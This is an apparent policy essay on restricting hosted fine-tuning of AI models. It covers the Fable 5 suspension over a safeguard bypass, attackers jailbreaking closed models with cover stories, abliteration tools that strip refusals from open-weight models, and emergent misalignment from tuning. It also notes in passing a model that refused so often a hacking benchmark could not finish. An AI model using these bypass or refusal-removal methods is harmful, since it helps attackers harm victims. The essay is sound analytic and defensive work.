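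Monitoring and revocation helped less where the group had already broken in. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to victims' networks to other teams, who would not need Claude to stay inside. A ban couldn't remove those teams, but a victim who received Anthropic's warning could. If the attacker had run an open-weight model on private machines, Anthropic could not have sent that warning, and the victims would have had to notice the intrusion themselves.

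The bans did not stop the method from spreading either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated had since adopted the method, and that free software now reproduces much of it.

That report covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case, of illicit distillation, involved Fable or the related Mythos models. This fits Anthropic's claim that its strongest safeguards work. But the public had access to Fable 5 for less than a third of the period, and the report would not include misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

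### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, but only to trusted security partners. Three days later it switched both off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon.

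The order came in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). American citizens could still use the models under the order, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers. Fable 5 alone had been available to hundreds of millions of people.

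Accounts of the reason for the restrictions differ. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. News Times, which carried Bloomberg's report, says he gave no basis for the restrictions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* helps to reconcile the two by noting that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence but didn't explain which military uses the models made possible.

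Anthropic gives a more specific trigger for the order: a report by Amazon researchers, which the government learned of before it acted. The researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also mentions a fear that a China-linked group might reach Mythos this way, but its sources for this are anonymous.

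Anthropic disputed the danger. It reports that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, but if the conclusion is right, the suspension did very little to hinder attackers who wanted to do what the Amazon researchers had done.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers began to get Fable 5 back the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier. The company says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupts more innocent programming work. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the government reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its new security commitments.

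The case is good evidence that a provider can withdraw a hosted model within hours, repair its safeguards and bring it back. It is much weaker evidence that withdrawal prevents harm, because Anthropic knew of no harmful result from the reported bypass. The suspension also hurt defenders. According to Baran, more than 100 security researchers objected that it was interfering with their work.

The government's legal power to order such a shutdown is less certain than the provider's ability to carry it out. The law covers exports, and a user who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain", and someone had already sued by 23 June. A provider acting under its own terms of service wouldn't need to rely on export law.

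A provider of hosted tuning can also disable one customer's tuned model and leave everyone else's running. Withdrawing the base model disables every version tuned from it, as OpenAI tells its customers. Neither step erases the answers an attacker has already saved.

### Losing an account or getting caught

The effect of a ban depends heavily on who holds the account. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, criminals stole a company's AI access key from one of its software suppliers and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Cancelling such a key ends the criminals' access, but the account holder is a victim of the theft.

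Resellers create a similar problem. When a software company builds a hosted model into its own product, the model's developer may see only one large business account, not the product's users. The reseller may know who they are, but then detection depends on how carefully it checks and whether it passes on what it finds.

Privacy terms limit how far back a provider can look. A provider that deletes each conversation immediately can't later connect requests that looked innocent separately, but many businesses would prefer that providers keep no data. Anthropic required customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it admits that this had "real costs" with customers.

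Even with good records, a provider may identify an attacker too late, and banning the account doesn't recover data that has already been stolen. Anthropic describes one attacker who went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, a breach of a software company went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

A ban can make the next attack harder. The attacker loses the tuned model and the money spent on it, and has to open another account or turn to an open-weight model. For someone with several stolen keys, that is a small setback and does little to deter them from trying.

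The prospect of arrest is a much better deterrent, but it requires the provider to connect an account to a person. Anthropic says on its *Threat Intelligence* page that it works out who is responsible "where the evidence allows". That evidence is often incomplete. Anthropic linked one 2026 operation to Russian espionage and knew one of its operators by an online handle, which falls well short of a name and address. Even if the hackers are identified, a government that employs them is unlikely to hand them over.

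Identification should matter more for a lone attacker who lives where the police would act. As a condition of getting Fable 5 back, Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity involving its two models to the government. Such a report can lead investigators to someone who tuned a model under their own verified name, but if the attacker used a stolen key, it may lead only to the key's owner. So at the same detection rate, a provider that checks identity properly before accepting a training file deters attackers more than one that accepts any working payment card.

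## Where do users go when hosted fine-tuning is withheld?

The argument that restricting hosted tuning achieves nothing assumes that attackers who can't tune a closed model can switch to an open-weight one and do about as well. Threat reports from 2025 and 2026 describe many attackers who used closed models although they could have downloaded open ones for free. None of the cases below involved an attacker tuning a closed model through its provider, so they are only indirect evidence about tuning.

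### What attackers use

The closest case to a direct test involves a ChatGPT account that OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on a campaign much like the one planned.

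The refusal evidently didn't stop the campaign, but it is less clear whether an open-weight model replaced ChatGPT. According to the user's reports, teams in the province had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, and the planners may have managed without AI. There was also little harm to prevent, since the most popular campaign meme OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views.

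Some groups use closed and open models together. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the October edition of its threat report, says the company increasingly finds attackers using several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to research and refine phishing automation they wanted to run on DeepSeek. Without ChatGPT, these users would still have had DeepSeek, but it would have been less useful to them because their plan would have been worse.

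Others stay with closed models even when switching looks easy. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that produced comments and cartoons attacking American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so the operators reached it through VPNs. OpenAI says it can't tell why they did this when capable Chinese models were available at home. Most of the posts got little or no response, even if ChatGPT's English was better.

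Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that one China-linked group tried a script that registers premium AI accounts, gets past the phone check and cancels them immediately. Another pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a relay, which spreads the cost and makes any single ban less disruptive. Google also found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial models.

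Researchers can sometimes read in malware's code which model it calls, so this evidence doesn't depend on a provider's account records. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russia-linked group APT28 uses, queries open models on the hosting platform Hugging Face, while PROMPTFLUX calls Gemini. Identifying the model is harder when it only helped write the code. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a criminal group's exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Google was highly confident that AI had helped because the script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini and names no other.

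The same report describes attackers experimenting with a plug-in for Claude Code that draws on more than 85,000 real software flaws, collected by a Chinese bug-reporting platform between 2010 and 2016. The plug-in gives the model relevant material so that it analyses code more like a specialist would. This substitutes for specialist tuning without changing the weights, and the attacker stays on a closed model. Withholding tuning does not prevent this, though the provider can still monitor the requests.

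### Counting uncensored models

Open-weight models that don't refuse requests are plentiful, and people now make many of them by abliteration, which involves no training. A program finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a model's refusals, then edits the weights so that the model can't produce that pattern. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that a free tool called Heretic does this with two lines of instructions, in as little as a few minutes. On one cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted help with scam calls.

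The published counts of uncensored models measure different things:

| Count | What it covers | Date | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,598 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | Published August 2025 | Lin and colleagues |
| 8,608 | Repositories in a study of models altered to weaken their safeguards | Published October 2025 | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* |
| Over 6,000 | Models listed on Hugging Face as abliterated | May 2026 | WYSU |
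| Over 6,500 | Models on Hugging Face tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | July 2026 | Stokel-Walker |

The largest count of uncensored models comes from Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. Testing hundreds of thousands of models one by one was impractical, so they mapped how models and training datasets descend from one another and had a program infer which models lacked safeguards. They tested 84 of the flagged models, and all were uncensored. With no errors in a random sample of that size, probably fewer than 4% of the flagged models were misclassified.

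*Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports millions of downloads of dangerously altered models. Its method is reliable, but its definition of such models is broad. The most popular model on its list, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral that never had moderation to remove. Most people who downloaded it were presumably building normal products. Download totals also include repeat downloads by the same person, so they measure supply and interest rather than crimes. Orr's company, Alice, sells AI security.

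Lin and colleagues also looked for people using these models, and found 52 web applications and 229 open-source applications built on uncensored models, plus 32 listings on three underground forums. Erotic role-play was a leading use, and some of it involved child sexual abuse material. Forum users also wanted malicious code and hacking help, and experienced members taught newcomers to build their own versions of commercial criminal chatbots. The 32 listings are few compared with the 11,598 models, but people have little reason to advertise a file that anyone can get free.

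Counts of abliterated models on Hugging Face can't show whether attackers moved to open models after OpenAI began closing its tuning service in May 2026. WYSU gives about 600 such models in 2024 and over 6,000 by the end of May 2026, so nearly all of that growth came before the closure could have had much effect. The July figure, from Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, can't extend the series because it includes two more tags.

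An attacker may not need an altered model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found that unmodified open-weight models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average, and modified ones with substantially more. Deleting every altered model from Hugging Face would not end the supply. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models had already spread to five other platforms, and Heretic's developer is preparing in case hosts take such models down.

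### Two readings of the same record

One reading is that attackers prefer closed models because they are better or easier to use, in which case withholding a closed service does hurt them. The other is that closed providers publish most of the detailed cases, and each provider can see only its own users. If OpenAI catches 20 attackers, its report will describe 20 ChatGPT users, whether 10 or 10,000 others are using open-weight models. OpenAI acknowledged in its June 2025 threat report that it sees only one part of the AI world.

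Evidence from outside the providers fills some of the gap, but not enough to estimate proportions. Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people got operational help from AI. These involved at least 11 tools, so one provider's records are a poor guide to overall use. Hadley also warns that arrests and prosecutions reflect what people were doing months or years earlier, so a recent move to abliterated models would barely show up yet.

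Nobody can work out from these reports what fraction of attackers use closed models, because the reporting is selective. But some attackers run VPNs, pool accounts and jailbreak closed models rather than use free open-weight ones, and selective reporting doesn't explain that effort. The GTG-1002 espionage group even invented a cover story to get Claude's help. For these attackers, at least, the open-weight models of the time weren't perfect substitutes.

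Cost may matter more than quality to attackers who choose closed models. Google says attackers use trial accounts to subsidise their operations, and a stolen access key lets them use a large model at someone else's expense. Security Affairs describes a black market in such keys. The largest open-weight models are expensive to run, so a criminal with a stolen key may find a closed model cheaper. If so, a hosting company that sold cheap, anonymous access to an uncensored Kimi K3 could draw many of these users away, even if closed models remained more capable.

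The record also weakens the case for restricting tuning in particular. These attackers got what they wanted from ordinary access to closed models by jailbreaking them, using cover stories or asking for help with harmless-looking parts of the job, so withholding tuning alone would have stopped none of them. Attackers who tune closed models may exist and go unnoticed, since tuning can hide a harmful purpose, but the threat reports so far contain little evidence that many attackers depend on tuning.

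### Where paying customers go

Honest customers have more to lose from switching, because they have products to keep running. They can put instructions and examples in the prompt, fine-tune an open-weight model, or find a provider that still offers fine-tuning of a closed one.

OpenAI says prompting is cheaper than fine-tuning, but that depends on volume. Suppose the plumbing supplier adds 30 sample emails and replies, about 10,000 tokens, to every request. At an invented price of $1 per million tokens, this adds one cent per email, or $100 a month for 10,000 emails. A company handling 10 million emails a month would pay an extra $100,000. Providers often discount text that repeats between requests, which reduces the extra cost, but a heavy user still has good reason to want the examples trained into the weights.

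In the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer complained of "huge hikes" in the prices of OpenAI's 2026 models and said the remaining products left no room for machine-learning experiments. Another guessed that tuning might return once OpenAI had computing power to spare. A handful of forum posts can't show where most customers went, but they suggest that some wanted tuning for needs that a better prompt doesn't meet.

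A customer who tunes an open-weight model gains control over it and takes on the safety work. Even tuning on harmless data can weaken the model's refusals, and the customer has to supply any filter. Mistral, for example, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against written rules, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A bank would probably install such a filter, but a two-person company might not, and its customers would then be using a less safe product than the hosted one it replaced.

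Negotiated access, such as Microsoft's gated tuning of GPT-5, suits large firms best. But even a small OpenAI customer can keep tuning GPT-4.1 mini by moving to Microsoft, and so can an attacker. One provider's restriction therefore hinders both legitimate customers and attackers less while a competitor sells nearly the same service.

### What researchers lose

Most published research that tunes language models could continue without hosted tuning. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) found 258 papers that used open models in ways that needed the weights. Tuning was the most common of these uses, appearing in 174 papers. None of 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 tuned either model. A separate search found eight papers that tuned closed models, all older OpenAI models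 tuned through OpenAI's service.

Those figures don't show what share of tuning research uses closed models, because Miller and colleagues chose the two samples differently and included no papers after 2024. Their explanation for the imbalance is more useful. OpenAI's service capped training files at 512 megabytes, offered only a few settings and reported only a few measures of how training had gone. Researchers couldn't inspect the model's internals or try a new training method. Most of the papers that tuned open models could not have done the same work through the service. Experiments on a closed model also can't be repeated once its developer retires it.

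Researchers did not always lose performance by using open models. A group at Ohio State University tuned several on chemistry data, and one of them then beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks.

Some safety research needs the closed model itself. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's service to tune GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The tuned model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They also found it in open-weight models, including a Qwen coding model, so other researchers could study the general effect without OpenAI. But showing that it happened in GPT-4o, a widely used model, required hosted tuning.

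Outside tests of a provider's own defences also depend on access to its fine-tuning service. Egler and colleagues could test OpenAI's checks, and show that eight attacks passed them, only because OpenAI let them submit fine-tuning jobs. A provider that ends the service has no such checks left to test, but one that limits it to selected customers still has them and would lose outside scrutiny unless it also admitted researchers.

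### Protection and cost tend to rise together

If a tuned open-weight model is nearly as good as a tuned closed one, neither attackers nor customers lose much when a provider withholds tuning. If the open-weight model is much worse, the restriction protects more people but also hurts customers more. Someone who says the restriction is pointless because open models are just as good can't also say it will ruin the provider's customers, unless attackers and customers need different things from the model.

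Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 customers and 20 attackers use a tuning service each year. A customer gains $100,000 from a tuned closed model, and an attacker succeeds with one 15% of the time if nobody interferes. The provider stops half of the attackers, and those 10 switch to an open-weight model.

| | Open model is a close substitute | Open model is a poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's gain with the open model | $90,000 | $40,000 |
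| Attacker's chance of success with the open model | 10% | 4% |
| Successful attacks that ending the service prevents | 0.5 a year | 1.1 a year |
| Cost to customers | $10 million a year | $60 million a year |
| Harm per attack at which ending the service breaks even | $20 million | About $55 million |

The restriction prevents about twice as many attacks when the open model is poor, but it is harder to justify because customers lose six times as much. Different numbers could reverse this result. To decide whether to restrict fine-tuning, a provider therefore needs to know how much its customers value the service as well as how large the capability gap is.

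Legitimate users and attackers often need different things. A plumbing supplier that wants correct part numbers can probably get them from a small open-weight model, while an attacker who needs a reliable browser exploit may find open models much less capable. In that case, withholding tuning of a frontier model from unknown customers would protect people with little harm to legitimate users. But open models already write phishing emails well, so a restriction meant to prevent phishing protects almost no one, and it leaves a researcher studying how GPT-4o changes under tuning with no substitute. A provider that sets one rule for every customer and every model cannot treat these cases differently.

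Restrictions also burden customers, while any benefit goes mainly to people who might otherwise be harmed in an attack. Customers can complain, negotiate or leave, but potential victims usually don't know that the provider is making a choice that affects them. A provider that listens only to its customers will therefore tend to restrict too little.

### Defenders who use open models

Security teams that lose access to a good model can suffer more successful attacks as well as lose money. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

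Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In its own tests, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark.

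Delangue runs a company that hosts open models, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but the incident is a real example of a defender benefiting from one. Hugging Face is a favourable case because it employs many people who know how to run a large model. Papadatos's hospital doesn't, and a free copy of GLM-5.2 would help it little unless a security company turned the model into a product. Papadatos has the better argument about speed of response for most organisations.

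SaferAI's results also support Delangue's argument, though. A model that won't complete a hacking benchmark may also refuse to help a security team understand an attack in progress, and the team will want one that does help. If providers withhold both closed models that will help and the means to tune them, some defenders will use open-weight models that are months behind. Those defenders lose part of the preparation time that AISI expects closed models to give them. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 to trusted security partners is one way around this problem, and a provider could offer tuning on the same terms. The small hospital would still benefit only if its security supplier were one of those partners.

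## How does the answer change as the gap widens or closes?

Once a closed model has a dangerous ability, restricting its fine-tuning protects people only until an open-weight model gains that ability too, because attackers can then tune the open-weight model instead. How much harm the restriction prevents depends on how long the open-weight model takes to catch up and on what defenders do in the meantime.

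### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new closed model is the first that criminals could tune to break into a common kind of company network. If the provider let anyone tune it, attackers would carry out 10 successful break-ins a month at first. Defenders start work on the day the model appears, and the monthly rate falls in a straight line to zero over 12 months. After *t* months the rate is 10(1 − *t*/12) break-ins a month, and the total over the 12 months is 60.

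Now suppose the provider withholds tuning, and an equally capable open-weight model arrives after *L* months. The restriction averts the attacks that would have happened before then. For lags of up to 12 months, their number is

10*L* − 5*L*²/12

Restricting fine-tuning averts about 33 attacks if open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 months, about 50 if they lag by 7 months, and none if there is no lag. The early months matter most because defences are weakest then, so extending the lag from 4 to 7 months averts only about 16 more attacks.

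If defenders do nothing, attackers keep succeeding 10 times a month, so a 4-month lag averts 40 of the 120 attacks in the first year. That is more than the 33 averted when defenders act, but 80 attacks still succeed that year instead of 27, and attacks continue afterward.

These results assume that the restriction stops every attack that tuning would have made possible. In practice, some attackers would jailbreak the untuned model or find another provider. The example also assumes that every attacker can run the open-weight model as soon as it is released. The effective lag is longer for someone with a single gaming GPU.

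The assumption about when defenders start matters even more. If they wait until the open-weight model arrives, the restriction delays the harm by four months but doesn't reduce it, because attackers still carry out 60 attacks.

The benefit of the restriction also depends on defenders working as fast with it as without it. Suppose that security companies need to tune the closed model too, and that losing access lengthens their work from 12 months to 18. With a 4-month lag, attackers using the open-weight model then carry out about 54 attacks, so the restriction averts 6 instead of 33. If the work takes longer than about 19 months, the restriction increases the total number of attacks. A provider that withholds tuning from the public therefore has a strong reason to offer it to trusted defenders.

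### How abilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a dangerous ability tends to appear first in a few expensive models and then spread. Money buys computing operations, and training turns those operations into performance. They write this as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *i* is the money spent, *f*ₕ gives the number of operations it buys, and *f*ₐ gives the performance those operations produce. Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ, so the same money buys a better model each year.

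This makes a given level of performance cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and raises the performance a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect. Smaller developers reach the leaders' earlier level, while the leaders move further ahead. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a chart that fits this pattern. It shows Chinese and American models both improving at hacking since early 2025, with the Chinese models consistently behind.

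The lead shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, the leaders had little left to gain and others could catch up. The same may happen with a harmful task, such as phishing, once a model does it well enough.

The main objection to applying this theory to hosted tuning is that it assumes people can use only the models they train themselves, an assumption Pilz and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a company that claimed in 2022 to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 training cost. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would still cost $10 million two years later, far more than most criminals could afford. But open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, because developers with large budgets pay for the training and then publish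 the weights. So the lag depends heavily on a few companies' decisions, and a single release can end it.

Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious users. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, developed a similar idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She calls the period an "adaptation buffer", a limited time when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

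Toner argues that governments can't keep a fixed level of AI ability from spreading for long, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, nuclear controls were partly enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium. An attacker needs nothing as scarce to obtain a published file of weights.

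Toner's buffer can start before the closed model exists, as soon as researchers can clearly forecast the ability. The buffer gets longer if they forecast the danger earlier or if the ability becomes widely available later. In the invented example, a 4-month lag leaves 27 attacks. Starting defenses two months before the closed model appears reduces that to 15, as does adding two months to the lag. But earlier warning helps even if the provider doesn't restrict tuning.

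Toner herself raises the main objection, that the buffer may be too short or the preparations too hard. Someone could also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. And a longer buffer helps only if there is something useful to do with the time. Biology is especially worrying because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, even a very capable model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a weaker one.

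Much of that work doesn't involve AI. Toner's examples include stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues for using measures like these alongside restrictions, since they reduce the harm from an ability that has already spread.

### What happened to Firefox

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, is one example of a defender using the time that a gap provides. It used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to look for flaws before the public could use a model of that strength. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview helped with 271 of the bugs fixed in one release, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. Mozilla's *Behind the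 Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists a fix for a flaw that had been in the code for 20 years.

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, concluded that the technology favours defenders if they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly. Getting patches to users quickly proved difficult. Mozilla publishes its fixes in the browser's public code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study a fix to learn what it repairs. Security researchers call the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines the patch gap.

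Anthropic reports that its closed model Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches, and that its publicly available models could also build some with their safeguards off. According to The Decoder, studying patches used to be slow, specialised work, and the delay protected people who hadn't yet updated.

By the autumn an open-weight model could do the same, as Epoch AI's $1,000 Firefox exploits showed. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 compromised every Firefox version released between 17 September and 26 October. The model had up to 48 hours to find an exploit, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers described the work to the model as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards blocked the work.

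The $1,000 figure excludes preparation costs. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline environment. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on an unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and the fix should make later attacks harder.

Epoch spent about $100,000 more on Google's Chrome without success, though the researchers don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe. Anthropic got a different result in a test that used publicly known flaws. Kumari reports that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a Chrome exploit for $20.40 in model fees and 20 minutes of human attention.

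The open-weight model came out in August, about four months after Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability. In those months, Mozilla fixed far more flaws than usual but didn't close the patch gap. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but an exploit that takes under two days to build can still arrive before the update. According to Anthropic figures cited by SecurityWeek, a Windows patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's managed devices, while Mythos Preview finished its Windows exploits within 18 hours. The blogger jyn argues that AI can now find and fix flaws quickly, and that the remaining difficulty is deploying the fixes.

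The invented example is probably too optimistic about defenders. Fixing old flaws reduces attacks, but each published fix also gives attackers a brief new opportunity until users install it. If successful attacks fell from 10 a month to 4 over the year, then stayed there because updates remained too slow, there would be 84 in the first year without a restriction. With a 4-month lag, a restriction would avert 36 of them, about 43%, compared with 56% in the original example, and attacks would continue at 4 a month afterwards. Ament and colleagues do not say whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

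### From no gap to a wide one

The table extends the invented example to other lags and slower defenders. It shows how many attacks a restriction averts before the open-weight model catches up. Without a restriction, attackers would succeed 60 times in total if defenders finish in 12 months and 180 times if they finish in 36.

| Lag | Defenders finish in 12 months | Defenders finish in 36 months | Defenders do nothing |
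|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 months | 33 | 38 | 40 |
| 7 months | 50 | 63 | 70 |
| 12 months | 60 | 100 | 120 |
| 18 months | 60 | 135 | 180 |

When open-weight models are as good at the attacker's task as the closed models customers could otherwise fine-tune, restricting fine-tuning prevents almost no harm, except from people who lack the hardware to run large open models.

When open-weight models are months behind, there is a fairly good case for temporarily restricting the tuning of the newest closed models. In hacking, most recent estimates put the gap between four and seven months. A provider could let security companies tune a new model during those months and open tuning to the general public afterwards. Most customers would have to wait, but that is better for them than losing the service permanently. This argument does not apply to GPT-4.1, which open-weight models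 overtook long ago.

A lag of a year or more gives the restriction much more time to work, but the extra time helps only if defenders still need it. In the table, defenders who finish in 12 months gain nothing from an 18-month lag. If they need three years, the same lag averts 135 of the 180 attacks. Honest customers also lose more when the lag is that long, and attackers have more reason to try other routes to the closed model. Pilz and colleagues mention stealing the weights, which restricting fine-tuning does not prevent.

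Open-weight models can also match closed models in one subject and be far behind in another. Kimi K3, for example, was close to the closed models on a general index but far behind at building browser exploits. At that time, a provider could have let customers tune a strong closed model to answer emails while blocking its use for exploit development, since open models could already do the first task but not the second.

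It is hard for a provider to restrict fine-tuning for hacking without also restricting it for ordinary programming. Rejecting training files about hacking isn't enough, because even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and filters can't reliably tell a customer's programming requests from an attacker's. If the provider can't separate the two, it has to restrict both as strictly as hacking requires or accept the risk.

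Hacking and biology also need separate treatment. Software companies can start shipping updates faster within months, whereas a new vaccine or a stockpile may take years. Even if the lag were the same in both fields, the restriction could avert more harm in biology, because defenders there need longer to prepare. Researchers have much better estimates of the lag in hacking than in biological misuse, so a provider knows less about the lag in the field where the extra time may matter most.

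### What moves the gap

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 465* that the gap between closed and widely available models will determine much of the policy debate over the next few years. Governments and the developers of both kinds of models can widen or narrow the gap.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can narrow the gap. American researchers and officials have accused Chinese developers of using it without permission. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable's best outputs to improve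 Kimi K3, The Decoder reports. Neither accusation proves that distillation caused the models' gains.

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a developer copying Claude's answers would collect plenty of general programming code but few exploits. A model trained on those answers might do well on general tests and badly on ExploitBench, as Kimi K3 did. This is plausible, but Moonshot may instead have trained the model less on hacking.

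Studies have found mixed results on how much ability distillation can transfer. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the results were close to ChatGPT's, but more careful tests showed that the models had mostly copied its style and gained little on tasks that the answers didn't cover well. In 2026, Jackson Kaunismaa and colleagues tuned open-weight models on a closed model's answers to harmless chemistry questions. This narrowed the gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted closed one on hazardous chemistry tasks by about 40%. Blocking dangerous answers therefore probably slows the spread of a dangerous ability without fully preventing it.

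Developers of open-weight models can also train them for hacking directly, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese labs are tuning theirs this way. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that Z.ai used AI agents to build training environments and, for some tasks, the reward signals. A developer that can make its own practice tasks depends less on copying a closed model. GLM-5.3 came out soon after Kimi K3 and could finish browser exploits that Kimi K3 could not. If such training works well, filters on closed models will do less to preserve the gap.

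Withholding hosted tuning doesn't stop distillation, because customers can collect a model's answers without tuning it. But it may remove one source of especially useful answers. A customer who used tuning to remove a closed model's refusals, and got its answers past the provider's filters, could train an open-weight model on those answers and would still have the training data if the provider later suspended the account.

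Access to computing power also affects the gap. Closed developers have increased their spending quickly, and Pilz and colleagues expect this spending and the developers' unpublished algorithms to extend their lead. Export controls on chips could widen the gap further by making it harder for Chinese developers to train the next open-weight model, though Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which those controls cover. Toner thinks that chip controls can realistically limit who builds the largest computing clusters but can't stop someone from assembling eight chips in a basement. The controls might therefore delay the release of a dangerous open-weight model, but they would do little to stop people from tuning one that is already out.

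A closed developer can also hold back its own model. Axios describes some American labs slowing their releases over security risks while Chinese labs press ahead. This can make the gap between public models look smaller even when the closed developer's private lead is growing. The private period can help defenders, because projects such as Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give them early access to strong models so they can find and fix flaws first.

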